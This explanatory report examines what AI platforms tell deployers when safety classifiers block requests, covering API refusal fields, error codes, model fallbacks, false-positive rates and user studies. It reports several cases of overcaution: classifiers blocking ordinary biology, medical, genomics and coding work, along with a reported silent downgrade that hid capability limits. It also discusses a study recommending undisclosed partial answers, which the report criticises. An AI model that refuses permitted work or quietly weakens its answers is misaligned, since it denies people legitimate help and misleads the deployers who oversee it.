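# What AI platforms should tell deployers, and log, when a safety filter blocks a request

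## How a safety block reaches a deployer

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell access to AI models through programming interfaces, and other businesses build products on them. A company that offers a model in this way is a platform. A business that builds a product or workflow on the model is a deployer. The person who uses that product is the end user, who usually has no contract with the platform. (The EU's AI Act gives "deployer" another meaning: whoever uses an AI system under their own authority.)

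Platforms run safety systems over this traffic to catch requests that could help someone build a weapon, break into a computer or abuse a child. Safety classifiers, which are separate models that score a request or an answer for a type of harm, do much of this screening. A high score can lead the platform to refuse the request, cut off the answer, delay it or pass the request to a weaker model. After repeated flags, the deployer can lose its account. All of these actions are safety blocks. Some affect legitimate requests, and Anthropic warns customers in *Our Approach to User Safety* to expect such false positives. The information a platform can usefully give a deployer about a block depends a good deal on where the block happened.

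### The path of one request

Suppose a firm sells a reference app to hospital pharmacies. A pharmacist asks the app how organophosphate insecticides poison the nervous system and which antidote to give. The app adds the firm's standing instructions and a page from a toxicology database to the question, then sends it all to a model. The firm may buy access to the model directly from its maker or through a cloud reseller such as Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry or Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which all offer other companies' models. The answer returns by the same route, often streamed a few words at a time.

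Seven things can stop the request or the answer. The pharmacist sees only what the app chooses to show her about any of them.

| What stops it | Who sets the rule | Who can see that it fired |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer's own filter | Deployer | Deployer |
| Configurable platform filter | Platform defines the categories, deployer sets the threshold | Deployer and platform |
| Reseller's own classifier | Reseller | Reseller, and the deployer through a code in the response |
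| Fixed safety classifier | Platform | Platform, and the deployer if the platform returns a code |
| Model refusal | Platform, through training | Whoever reads the answer; usually no code marks it |
| Check after the answer or action | Platform or reseller | Platform or reseller, and the deployer if it receives an error or alert |
| Account-level enforcement | Platform or reseller | Deployer, through errors or email |

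The firm may screen the pharmacist's question before it sends anything to the model. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* describes a free Moderation API that deployers can use for this. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* suggests restricting end users to a limited set of prompts, and warning, throttling or suspending those who repeatedly break the rules. A block at this stage is the deployer's decision, even if the deployer uses another company's classifier, so the platform has little to explain.

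When a filter is configurable, the platform and the deployer share responsibility for what it does. On Amazon Bedrock, the deployer builds a "guardrail" from policies such as denied topics, word filters and the masking of sensitive information. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the guardrail first checks the user's question against all the policies in parallel. If the question fails, Bedrock discards the model's work and sends the app a message that the deployer wrote in advance. If the question passes, the guardrail checks the model's answer too, and either replaces a failing answer with the deployer's message or masks the sensitive part.

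Microsoft adds two checkpoints for agents, meaning models that act through software tools. One scans what the agent proposes to send to a tool, and the other scans what the tool returns. For hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, the deployer chooses how severe the content must be before the filter acts. Microsoft describes the setting that flags the most content as the "least restrictive", which is easy to misread. Only customers Microsoft has approved can switch the filters off. Google leaves more to the deployer. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the configurable filters are off by default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onward, though fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal data remain.

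A deployer that sets the threshold still doesn't control the classifier behind it. AWS automatically updates the models behind its guardrails, so they could block a question today that they allowed last month, even if the deployer hasn't changed any settings. But Google does not update the configurable filter for a model version it has already released.

Resellers add a layer of filtering that the deployer may not know about. Google uses a classifier to check for child sexual abuse material in images sent to the Claude models it hosts. Google's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that this classifier is separate from Anthropic's own filters. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* attributes refusals on its service to several layers: the model's training, the model maker's usage policy and Amazon's own protections.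 It advises blocked customers to check the policies and then test models on their own data. That may get the pharmacy app working again, but the firm still won't know which layer blocked the request.

The reseller arrangement also determines which company holds the evidence about a block. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock, Amazon generally retains all traffic for up to 30 days, may have its staff review what a classifier flags, and does not share the retained material with Anthropic, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic operates the service, reviews the flagged content and stores the classifier scores, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. A Foundry customer who contacts support needs two request numbers because Microsoft and Anthropic trace the request in separate systems.

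Deployers cannot adjust fixed safety classifiers. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists classifiers for cyberattacks, biological harm, the development of competing models and attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning, plus a general category for other harms. The pharmacist's request could easily trigger the biology classifier. On its high-end Fable models, Anthropic intends to catch a large fraction of the biology queries it considers dual-use, including toxicology, and its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* advises against using those models for professional biology research. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so the database page that the app attached could trigger the block. In that case, a notice telling the pharmacist to rephrase her question would mislead her about the cause.

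The main model can also decline in its own words. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three cases. Classifier refusals carry a machine-readable marker, failed input checks return an error, and model refusals are standard text, which the deployer's software receives in the same form as any other answer.

In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, Mujtaba (2026) reported that requests about booking medical appointments and building job-portal features returned a stock apology, although the violence and self-harm filters were already set to their lowest level of blocking. One reply on Microsoft's support forum blamed a built-in safety layer and the filters against jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules). A Microsoft moderator suspected that the newer models were stricter. Moving the service to another data-centre region then fixed the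 problem, and the first respondent found server load "highly plausible" as a cause. Nobody in the thread traced a request. This is only one case, but it shows how little a deployer can work out from the refusal text alone.

Some checks run only after the model has acted. Suppose the pharmacy app also lets an agent delete duplicate patient records. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously and can stop the conversation if the agent may have misread its instructions. By then the agent may have deleted the records, and stopping the conversation does not restore them. OpenAI cautions that a flag means the agent's actions need review and does not establish that the user broke a policy. The monitoring does not cover requests made through OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, so coverage depends on which interface the deployer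 uses.

Flags also add up across requests. OpenAI describes a process for GPT-5 in which an organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds gets errors and a warning email. The organisation loses access to the model if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. A deployer can send a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, which lets OpenAI block one user instead of the whole organisation. Anthropic may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly violate its policies. A platform can therefore block one customer's request and allow the same request from another because their past traffic differs.

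### What comes back

The simplest outcome is a refusal before any output, but platforms report it in different ways. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* specifies an error when the filter rejects a prompt, whereas Anthropic returns a refusal as a successful response with no content. A deployer that watches only its error rate will miss Anthropic's refusals, and Anthropic advises customers to count them separately.

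An answer stops partway through when a classifier flags text that is already streaming. Anthropic tells deployers to discard the partial output. The deployer's server can do that, but a pharmacist using the product may already have read half of a dosing instruction. OpenAI customers under zero data retention, which means the platform does not store the content of requests, may also receive errors partway through a stream, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*.

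With a fallback, another model, usually a less capable one, answers instead. Anthropic's own apps switch automatically, show a notice and label the answer with the model that wrote it. Deployers who use the programming interface must configure the fallback themselves. The response then names the model that answered, and the pharmacy firm decides whether to show that name to anyone. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a fallback that routed high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model, to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2.

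Safety checks can delay a response, which is easy to mistake for a slow connection. OpenAI may hold back a streamed answer while it runs further checks, then either release it in full or stop the request before any text appears. OpenAI also tells users that after a series of biology or cybersecurity requests that look risky, the extra checks may temporarily apply to all requests from the account, on any subject. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user sees a message about the check and can choose to retry with a faster, weaker model. In another company's product, the end user sees only a pause unless the deployer explains it.

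In a silent downgrade, the platform weakens the answer for safety or policy reasons and tells neither the deployer nor the end user. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits on how effectively it answered requests about developing frontier AI models. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and after criticism it decided to make them visible. A silent downgrade is worse for a deployer than an outright refusal, because the deployer has no reason to retry, warn the end user or doubt the answer.

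A suspension also stops later requests, including harmless ones. If the platform suspends the whole organisation, every pharmacy that uses the app loses the service at once.

### Four duties, and the party in the middle

People who complain that a platform "gave no explanation" may be missing any of four things: notice that a safety system acted, a reason that identifies the rule or category behind the action, a log of the action, or a way to contest the block. Contesting a block means asking the platform to look again and, if the block was a mistake, to lift it or fix the filter.

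Platforms can supply any of these without the others. An earlier version of Anthropic's interface gave deployers notice without a reason. It marked a classifier refusal as a refusal but included no further message, and left the deployer to write one. Anthropic has since added a category and a short explanation, although both can be empty.

A developer's post on OpenAI's community forum, *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, describes a warning and an appeal that OpenAI answered. According to the post, the answer did not identify the prompt that triggered the warning or the policy that applied, which left the developer unsure how to continue with ordinary software work. The post gives only the developer's side, but it is hard to argue an appeal without knowing what to rebut.

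Logging and notice can each happen without the other. A platform can store classifier scores for a request without telling the deployer. A deployer can also receive a clear refusal but keep no record of it because its monitoring counted the response as a success. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* describes a mode that reports what a filter detected but lets the content through. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered, with an error marker in the response. A log that records only blocks would miss both of these events.

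The deployer needs all four because it has obligations on two sides. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 makes the customer responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what people do through its application. xAI, which makes the Grok models, holds its customers responsible for each end user and states that its licence creates no direct contract between xAI and those users. The pharmacy firm is therefore responsible to the platform for the pharmacist's conduct and may lose its access because of it.

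The firm also answers to the pharmacist for a decision it did not make. She will complain to the firm that sold her the app, and it has to tell her whether to rephrase, wait, use another source or stop asking. Platforms leave this conversation to the deployer. Anthropic asks deployers to write their own refusal messages, and OpenAI, in *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, suggests that they build a screen where end users can review what a stopped agent did. OpenAI also says there that in some cases, such as requests under zero data retention, it cannot give a detailed explanation of what it detected. In those cases, the firm has to check the agent's unfinished work and can tell the pharmacist very little about why the agent stopped.

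## What deployers and end users need a reason for

If a safety filter blocks the pharmacist's question, she has probably done nothing wrong. Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter can block far more legitimate requests than harmful ones.

Suppose a hypothetical platform receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It blocks 950 harmful requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, so only about 9% of the 10,940 blocked requests are harmful.

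Catching more of the harmful requests would barely raise the share of blocked requests that are harmful. A filter that caught all 1,000 would still block the same 9,990 legitimate ones, so the share would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Reducing false positives would help much more. If the filter wrongly blocked 0.1% of legitimate requests instead of 1%, about half of the blocked requests would be harmful.

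The share of blocks that are mistakes also varies between deployers. A firm that sells only to hospital pharmacies probably sends many requests about poisons but almost none that are harmful, so nearly all of its blocks will be mistakes.

### How often filters block legitimate requests

Published figures run from under 1% to nearly 100%, largely because they measure different things.

The lowest block rates come from platforms' own traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers that Anthropic had built against a narrow set of weapons-related requests. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of real conversations. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's much broader classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks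 and averages over many users who presumably never ask about biology.

Biologists fared far worse. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The classifier blocked a wide "safety margin" of requests that were very likely benign. In August Anthropic retrained it, and biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Deployers can't work out from this relative figure how many legitimate requests the filter still blocks.

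Anthropic also defines false positives inconsistently. The August post uses the term for very low-risk requests that fall inside the safety margin. The safety documentation for Fable 5.1 uses it only for requests that Anthropic did not intend the classifier to block, which excludes harmless requests that the company blocks out of caution. A deployer comparing false-positive rates has to check which definition applies.

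Independent testing found high block rates in the affected subjects. The unsigned *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* put 120 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, to Fable 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of them (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The classifier blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 8 of the 15 in college medicine. It blocked none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, and Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time, but chance is unlikely to explain why all 15 biology questions were blocked.

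*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects results from professional evaluators. Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its broad index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, it fell back on about 35%. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. There were no blocks on 15 computer-security questions from the MMLU test, so blocking probably depends on the type of task as well as the subject.

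Fable 5 is unusually cautious, so a comparison across companies gives a better picture of the field. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts come in sets of three, which pose the same kind of task for different targets. In one set, the task is to design a molecule that binds to an ordinary human protein, then to a tuberculosis protein, then to a bacterial toxin. The researchers ran each prompt five times, and three other AI models classified the answers. Refusal rates across the models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% on the same prompts. In one group of 60 trials with only harmless targets, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time.

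The models that refused most were not the best at telling risky prompts from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues measured this with Youden's J, which here is roughly the share of risky prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting risky prompts. These figures cover all refusals, including those the main model writes itself.

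A low refusal rate can still matter if the refusals fall on urgent questions. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark of military questions, Qwen 3 Next 80B refused 1.7% of the questions and Claude 4.5 Haiku refused 1.1%. The refusals tended to concentrate on high-stakes questions, such as when forces may engage a target or how they must handle detainees.

Individual complaints show what kind of work gets blocked, though not how often. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a customer whose sessions switched to Opus 4.8 on the first message, even when it was only "hello!". Another customer said Fable 5 refused to edit a security architect's résumé. Osmani, a software developer, lost access to Fable 5 over a statistics calculator for clinical trials. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy,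 who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

### What a deployer does with a reason

A deployer has at least six uses for a reason, and they call for different information.

| Task | Information the deployer needs |
|---|---|
| Correct the request | Which part triggered the block: the end user's words, the standing instructions, an attached file or the answer |
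| Change a filter setting | Which filter acted, the category and severity it assigned, and whether the deployer can adjust it |
| Choose another model or apply for trusted access | Whether the platform means to block this kind of request, and on which models |
| Tell abuse from error | The category, the request itself, and which end user sent it |
| Inform the end user | The category in plain words, whether a retry could help, and which model answered |
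| Meet its own legal duties | Which case the block affected, when, and whether the model finished the task |

For correcting a blocked request, knowing which part of it triggered the filter is more useful than knowing the harm category, because the triggering text can be quite different from the harm the filter looks for. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* warns that filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons may also react to strings of encoded data, the long identifiers that programmers use for versions of their code, and overly complex standing instructions, because these can look like attempts to disguise a request. A software firm that knew the identifiers were the trigger could remove them in a few minutes. If the platform told it only that the request matched the weapons category, the firm would search its prompts for chemistry that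 isn't there.

**Changing a setting.** In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering* (Pierre-Yves, 2025), a developer describes a French chatbot that was supposed to ask new users whether they preferred formal or informal address. Microsoft's filter blocked the line and labelled it "Sexual (medium)". The label was absurd but useful, because it showed that a configurable filter had acted, in which category and at what level. If the developer set that category to block only high-severity content, the line should pass. He had already tried rephrasing the line, rewriting the standing instructions and switching to English, and a Microsoft moderator pointed him to the severity settings.

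Mujtaba, whose medical-booking requests came back with a stock apology, had no such label. The people who tried to help suggested turning off Microsoft's jailbreak detection or applying for permission to disable content filtering altogether. Either step would have removed protections from a live service, although nobody had shown that those protections caused the refusals. Withholding the reason could easily have made the product less safe.

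**Choosing a model.** Rob Patro, who maintains a widely used genomics program, wanted Fable 5 to help rewrite it in another programming language. He wrote a detailed plan with implementation and testing instructions, but Fable 5 immediately flagged it and offered to pass it to Opus 4.8 (Patro, 2026, *Fable is not a useful model*). Patro wanted to know why, because his next step depended on the reason. If a stray phrase had triggered the classifier, he could edit the plan. If Anthropic meant to keep Fable 5 from working on genomics software, editing wouldn't help, and he should use another model or ask for an exemption.

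Deployers can work out some of this by testing. The biology software company LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 nearly always refused tasks about pathogens. It also refused some less obviously risky analyses of the human genome, such as how genetic variants affect a patient's response to a drug. It never refused tasks about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice. A deployer could use this pattern to decide which model to use for each task. But each deployer has to pay for its own tests, and the results may be out of date once the classifier changes.

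Telling deployers which model answered also affects how they judge quality. When Vals AI counted Fable 5's refusals as failures instead of letting Opus 4.8 answer, the overall score in its tests fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. A company that builds tools for chemists would need to take that drop into account, though a law firm could ignore it.

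**Telling abuse from error.** In the hypothetical example above, a request flagged once has about a 9% chance of being harmful. Suppose that 0.1% of users are always harmful, the rest never are, and the filter's errors are independent. A second flag on the same user would raise the chance to about 90%. This is the intuition behind acting against repeat offenders.

But the errors are not independent. A biology teacher whose ordinary questions trigger the filter will keep triggering it, as the 15 blocked questions out of 15 suggest, so ten flags are hardly more informative than one. A count of flags therefore can't distinguish her from an attacker. The deployer may know that she is a teacher, which the platform usually doesn't. It can often tell the difference if it also knows the flag's category and can match the flag to a request and an end user.

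**Informing the end user and meeting legal duties.** For these tasks, deployers need less technical detail, but they need to be able to link a block reliably to a particular case. Suppose a lender uses a model to summarise loan applications, and a filter blocks one applicant's bank statements. If the lender then turns her down, US law requires it to give her specific reasons. It can't give them honestly unless it knows that the model never read the statements. The lender has little use for the category of harm, but it needs to know which application the block affected and at what stage, so that a person can read the statements before anyone decides.

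### What an end user does with a reason

The pharmacist has fewer decisions to make, but less time to make them. She first needs to know that a safety filter acted, or she may mistake the block for a technical fault and keep sending the same question. She can then decide whether to rephrase if she knows whether her own words caused the block and whether the filter covers all of toxicology, in which case rewording won't help. Before relying on an answer, she needs to know whether a weaker model wrote it and whether anything is missing. She should also know whether the block counts against her or her hospital, and whom to tell if it was a mistake.

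A message like this would probably be enough for her: "An automatic safety filter stopped this question. It sometimes stops legitimate questions about poisons, and rewording is unlikely to help. Please call the poison centre." She has no use for a classifier score. The firm can write this message only if the platform gives it a category and indicates whether a retry could work.

Compare the message that Anthropic's coding tool returned in the MMLU test. It told the tester that the request "appears to violate our Usage Policy". A student who had asked about giraffes would learn from this that she was under suspicion, but not what to do next. Given the base rates, a message that accuses the user will often accuse the wrong person. (Whether a platform can state the true cause at all is a separate problem.)

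Without an explanation, users come up with their own. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, reports that the developer Pietro Schirano accused Claude models of trying to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". He built a tool that sends any such work to other models, and complained that Claude would admit a mistake but not explain it. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research when it serves them, though it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training. Suspicion was understandable after the hidden limits on Fable 5 in June, and Anthropic lost traffic because of it, whether or not Schirano was right.

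### How people react to refusals and explanations

The best direct evidence on AI refusals comes from Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*. They asked 480 people in the US to rate eight chatbot answers each, which gave 3,840 ratings. For each question, the researchers assigned the participant a motive. A request for classic jokes, for example, might come from a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or from someone looking for material to offend people. The participant then saw one of five kinds of answer:

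- a full answer
- a flat refusal
- a refusal with an explanation
- a "redirection", which openly declines but offers related information
- "partial compliance", which gives general information without details that the user could act on.

Participants rated each answer on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, transparency and frustration. They liked full answers best, even when their assigned motive was malicious. Partial compliance came second, lowering every positive rating less than half as much as flat refusals did. Explained refusals and redirections came next, with explained refusals slightly ahead, especially on transparency. Flat refusals did worst, particularly on helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. The assigned motive made very little difference to the ratings, which depended mainly on whether the answer matched what the participant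 expected.

Based on this result, Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance, which they define as giving a deliberately vague or incomplete answer without disclosing that the model is withholding anything. That advice seems risky for business products, because a deployer would have trouble telling such an answer from a silent downgrade. The participants were also playing a role and judging a single prepared answer that they didn't have to use. A pharmacist who discovered at the bedside that the dose was missing might rate the same answer much lower.

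The ratings also suggest that a platform could end up concealing its refusals if it tunes them for user satisfaction. Participants liked partial compliance without a notice more than redirection, which is the closest of the five response types to a partial answer with an honest notice. The study supports explaining a refusal over refusing flatly, but the advantage is modest.

Besides satisfaction, an explanation can be judged by whether people behave differently afterwards, and the main evidence on this comes from social media. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) studied a sample of 32 million posts on Reddit, a site of user-run discussion forums where moderators remove posts that break a forum's rules, sometimes with an explanation. In its regression models, explanations were associated with lower odds that a user's later posts would be removed,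 and explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. The study did not assign explanations at random, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of forums and moderators that give them.

The finding about later behaviour applies only partly to AI platforms. A Reddit user whose post breaks a forum's rules can learn the rule and follow it next time, but a pharmacist whose legitimate question about insecticides is blocked has no rule to learn. If an explanation leads her to stop asking such questions, blocks will fall, but the app will be less useful. Blocks will also fall if an attacker learns to disguise his requests. A fall in later blocks is therefore much weaker evidence of success for an AI platform than a fall in removals is for a forum.

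The two settings also differ in who can act on the explanation. On Reddit, the person who receives it wrote the post. In a deployer's product, the trigger may be in standing instructions that the end user has never seen, so the explanation has to reach the deployer to have any effect. The Reddit case is most similar when the deployer wrote the text that triggered the block and can change it, as with Pierre-Yves's line about formal address. The result about bots is also encouraging for platforms, which handle too many requests for staff to explain each block by hand.

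## What platforms return when they block a request

The pharmacy firm can only pass on a reason that reaches its software. When a platform blocks a request, it sends back a status number and named fields that give the details. Status 200 means the request went through, and 400 means the platform rejected it. If a field takes its value from a fixed list, that value is a reason code, and software can act on it directly. For example, the firm's app could show one message for a biology block and another for a cybersecurity block.

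All five platforms signal most blocks, but how much they explain the reason varies widely. They generally give the most detail for filters the deployer has configured. Anthropic is a partial exception, because it names a category for blocks by classifiers the deployer can't change.

### Anthropic's refusal fields

When a classifier stops a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic returns status 200, an empty `content` field and a `stop_reason` of `refusal`. Another field, `stop_details`, holds the reason. For the pharmacist's question about insecticides, the important part might look like this:

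```
"stop_reason": "refusal",
"stop_details": {
  "category": "bio",
  "explanation": "(a sentence for people to read)"
}
```

Anthropic's five category codes are `cyber`, `bio`, `frontier_llm` (competing models), `reasoning_extraction` and `general_harms`. For every category except `reasoning_extraction`, the documentation warns that harmless or beneficial work can also trigger the classifier. The category determines whether Anthropic charges for a refusal that arrives before any output.

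The `bio` code is enough for the pharmacy firm to choose a message or try another model. It doesn't show whether the pharmacist's words, the firm's standing instructions or the attached toxicology page triggered the classifier. Anthropic returns no score either, so the firm can't tell a borderline case from a clear one.

Deployers get the most practical help with `reasoning_extraction`. Anthropic lists wording that commonly causes these refusals, such as a request for a scratchpad section before the answer or for a "reasoning" field in structured output. It warns that the wording may be in the standing instructions or a software tool's description, and it suggests alternatives, such as asking for a short explanation of the answer. Deployers still have to find the wording that caused the refusal, but they can use the list to search for it. Anthropic offers no comparable guidance for `bio`.

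The `explanation` field mostly restates the category in a sentence. Anthropic's example is "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm". Anthropic may change the wording at any time, so it advises deployers to display the text and not to write software that searches it for particular words.

Both `category` and `explanation` can also be null (empty). Anthropic describes null as a normal and permanent value for refusals that don't fit a named category, so a deployer has no reason to expect an explanation later. It isn't clear what these refusals are, because the `general_harms` category already covers the parts of the usage policy outside the other four, which seems to leave very little.

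Even so, deployers now get much more information than they did in 2025, when a refusal carried no reason. According to Anthropic's documentation for the Claude 4 models, the deployer also had to remove or rewrite the refused turn, or the refusals would continue. Anthropic provided a test phrase that triggers a refusal, so that deployers could check how their software handled one.

Anthropic added the reason fields within about a year. By April 2026, its Ruby software library included `category` and `explanation`, either of which could be null. The 2025 documentation also said the refusal code would eventually cover refusals by the model itself, but the current page describes the code only for classifiers.

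### Anthropic's fallback record

A deployer can ask Anthropic to retry a refused request on another model, either one that Anthropic recommends for the category or one from a list of up to three that the deployer supplies. If another model answers, the response names it in the `model` field. It also contains a `fallback` block at the point where one model took over from the other:

```
"trigger": {"type": "refusal", "category": "bio"},
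"from": {"model": "claude-fable-5"},
"to": {"model": "claude-opus-4-8"}
```

This is the most complete record of a downgrade that any of the five platforms documents. It shows the deployer why the switch happened and between which models. The `usage.iterations` field also lists every attempt, including those that ended in a refusal. Anthropic does not publish its recommended fallback for each model and category, so a deployer that uses the default has to read the response to learn which model it is.

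The record is easy to misread, though, if the classifier acts while an answer is streaming. The fallback model continues from the partial text, so the pharmacist could receive an answer that Fable 5 began and Opus 4.8 finished. Software that stores the model's name from the start of the stream will attribute the whole answer to Fable 5. When the deployer doesn't use streaming, Anthropic drops the partial text and the second model starts afresh.

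Later messages in the same conversation are a bigger problem, because the second model can answer them without a `fallback` block. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic may send new messages straight to that model, to avoid paying for attempts that the classifier would probably stop again. The answers carry no `fallback` block because no model declined the new message. If the pharmacy app shows a notice whenever it finds a `fallback` block, the pharmacist would see the notice once, then receive several more answers from the weaker model without it. To avoid this, the app has to check the `model` field in every response or look for a `fallback_message` entry in `usage.iterations`.

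If the fallback model is overloaded or the deployer has used up its quota, Anthropic skips the second attempt and returns the original refusal, with a `recommended_model` field that may suggest a model to retry with. The firm could then tell the pharmacist that trying again might work, which would usually be bad advice after a refusal. Automatic fallback on Anthropic's servers is still in beta. It isn't available for Claude Haiku 5.5 or for batch requests, where a refused item comes back marked `succeeded`.

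### OpenAI's error codes

OpenAI reports blocks as errors. For models that it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity risk, it uses the code `cyber_policy`, which identifies the subject but covers two different situations. OpenAI returns it after temporarily revoking access to a model because of repeated suspicious activity. For customers under zero data retention, OpenAI also returns it when it stops a single suspicious request. A security firm that has lost one request can carry on with its other work, but a firm that has lost access to the model needs to contact support and move its customers elsewhere. The documentation lists no separate code to distinguish the two situations.

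The code `invalid_prompt` covers even more. Powell (2025), in *Tracking ID Q_3X-BQ0 and Incident ID 690203503*, posted a warning from Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models. The warning included two versions of this error, one for attempts to extract a model's reasoning and one for biosecurity. The fields looked like this in both:

```
"code": "invalid_prompt",
"type": "invalid_request_error",
"param": null
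```

Only the `message` text differed. In the reasoning version, OpenAI told the customer that the prompt had been flagged as a possible violation of the usage policy, and linked to advice on writing prompts. In the biology version, OpenAI said it had limited access to information that could help or harm people, and linked to a blog post and to the Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave. A deployer's software would have to search the message text to tell the two apart, a practice Anthropic warns its own customers against.

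Powell asked which prompt had caused the warning. Twelve days later, a moderator on Microsoft's support forum replied without identifying one, but relayed suggestions from the product team, including removing phrases such as "think step by step" and "explain your reasoning". Those phrases are common in ordinary business prompts, and someone who had just read about a policy violation would probably search for harmful content first. With a separate code for reasoning extraction, like Anthropic's, Powell's team would have known from the start to look for prompts that ask for the model's reasoning.

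The `invalid_prompt` code isn't reliable evidence that anything was wrong with the prompt, either. In August 2025, a developer reported on OpenAI's forum that simple requests were returning the code, but only with GPT-5 (*Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*). OpenAI's incident notice *Elevated error rates with the invalid_prompt error code* (2026) records an incident of about 85 minutes on 29 July 2026 but gives no cause. Some deployers may well have spent that time looking for faults in prompts that were fine.

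As of August 2026, OpenAI's general guide to errors included neither `cyber_policy` nor `invalid_prompt`. Its entry for a rejected request advised developers to check for missing parameters, wrong formats and excessive size. The guide was more precise about billing and usage, listing four separate codes for running out of credit or reaching a spending or usage limit, each with a cause and a remedy.

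After OpenAI cuts off an end user, it returns another error, `identifier blocked`, on every GPT-5 request for that user. Unlike `cyber_policy`, this error makes clear that the problem is the user, not the latest request.

People who use OpenAI's own products see sentences instead of codes. In June 2026 OpenAI listed the wording of these messages in a help article. While a check is running, Codex shows a notice that begins "This request requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time". OpenAI promises that the retry option offered with this notice won't switch models without telling the user. If the answer fails the check, the user sees "This content can't be shown".

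Older versions of these products showed a more specific message: "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk". Another version referred to biological safety risk. These messages named the risk category and revealed that the user's recent history had contributed. The replacements do neither. They are less accusing, which matters when most flagged users are innocent, but users can't tell whether the latest request or an earlier conversation caused the delay. OpenAI could have named the category without accusing the user.

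By late July, OpenAI had removed the exact wording from the article, now called *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. The article still asks customers who report a mistake to include the exact safety message they received, the model, the time and the request ID.

### Scores from filters that deployers configure

Microsoft, Google and Amazon provide much more detail about the filters that deployers can adjust. Microsoft calls its version annotations. For each of four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm), an annotation gives a severity level and shows whether the filter blocked the text. A block for violence would include something like this:

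```
"violence": {"filtered": true, "severity": "medium"},
"self_harm": {"filtered": false, "severity": "safe"}
```

If the filter rejects a prompt, these details come with an error whose code is `content_filter`. If the filter stops the model's answer, `content_filter` appears in the `finish_reason` field.

The labels can show which setting to change, as with Pierre-Yves's French chatbot. dw-eastwind (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, describes a quotation system for industrial safety equipment. A customer searched for a gas detection tube, which workplaces use to measure low concentrations of gas, and Microsoft's filter blocked the request. The response labeled every category safe except one related to physical harm, which it labeled medium severity. The developer guessed that the filter had matched a chemical term in the product's name. Microsoft blocks at medium severity and above by default,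 so a higher threshold should let the search through.

Some of Microsoft's other filters return less. Jailbreak detection, for example, reports only whether it detected an attack and whether it blocked the text. The filter for copyrighted code returns more. It provides the applicable licence and a link to the public repository where the same code appears, so the deployer can check the filter's decision.

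Microsoft's groundedness filter, which checks whether an answer is supported by the documents supplied with the request, can give the start and end positions of the text it flags, but only in annotate mode, which lets the answer through. A deployer that sets the filter to block does not get the positions, even though they would save the most work when an answer is blocked.

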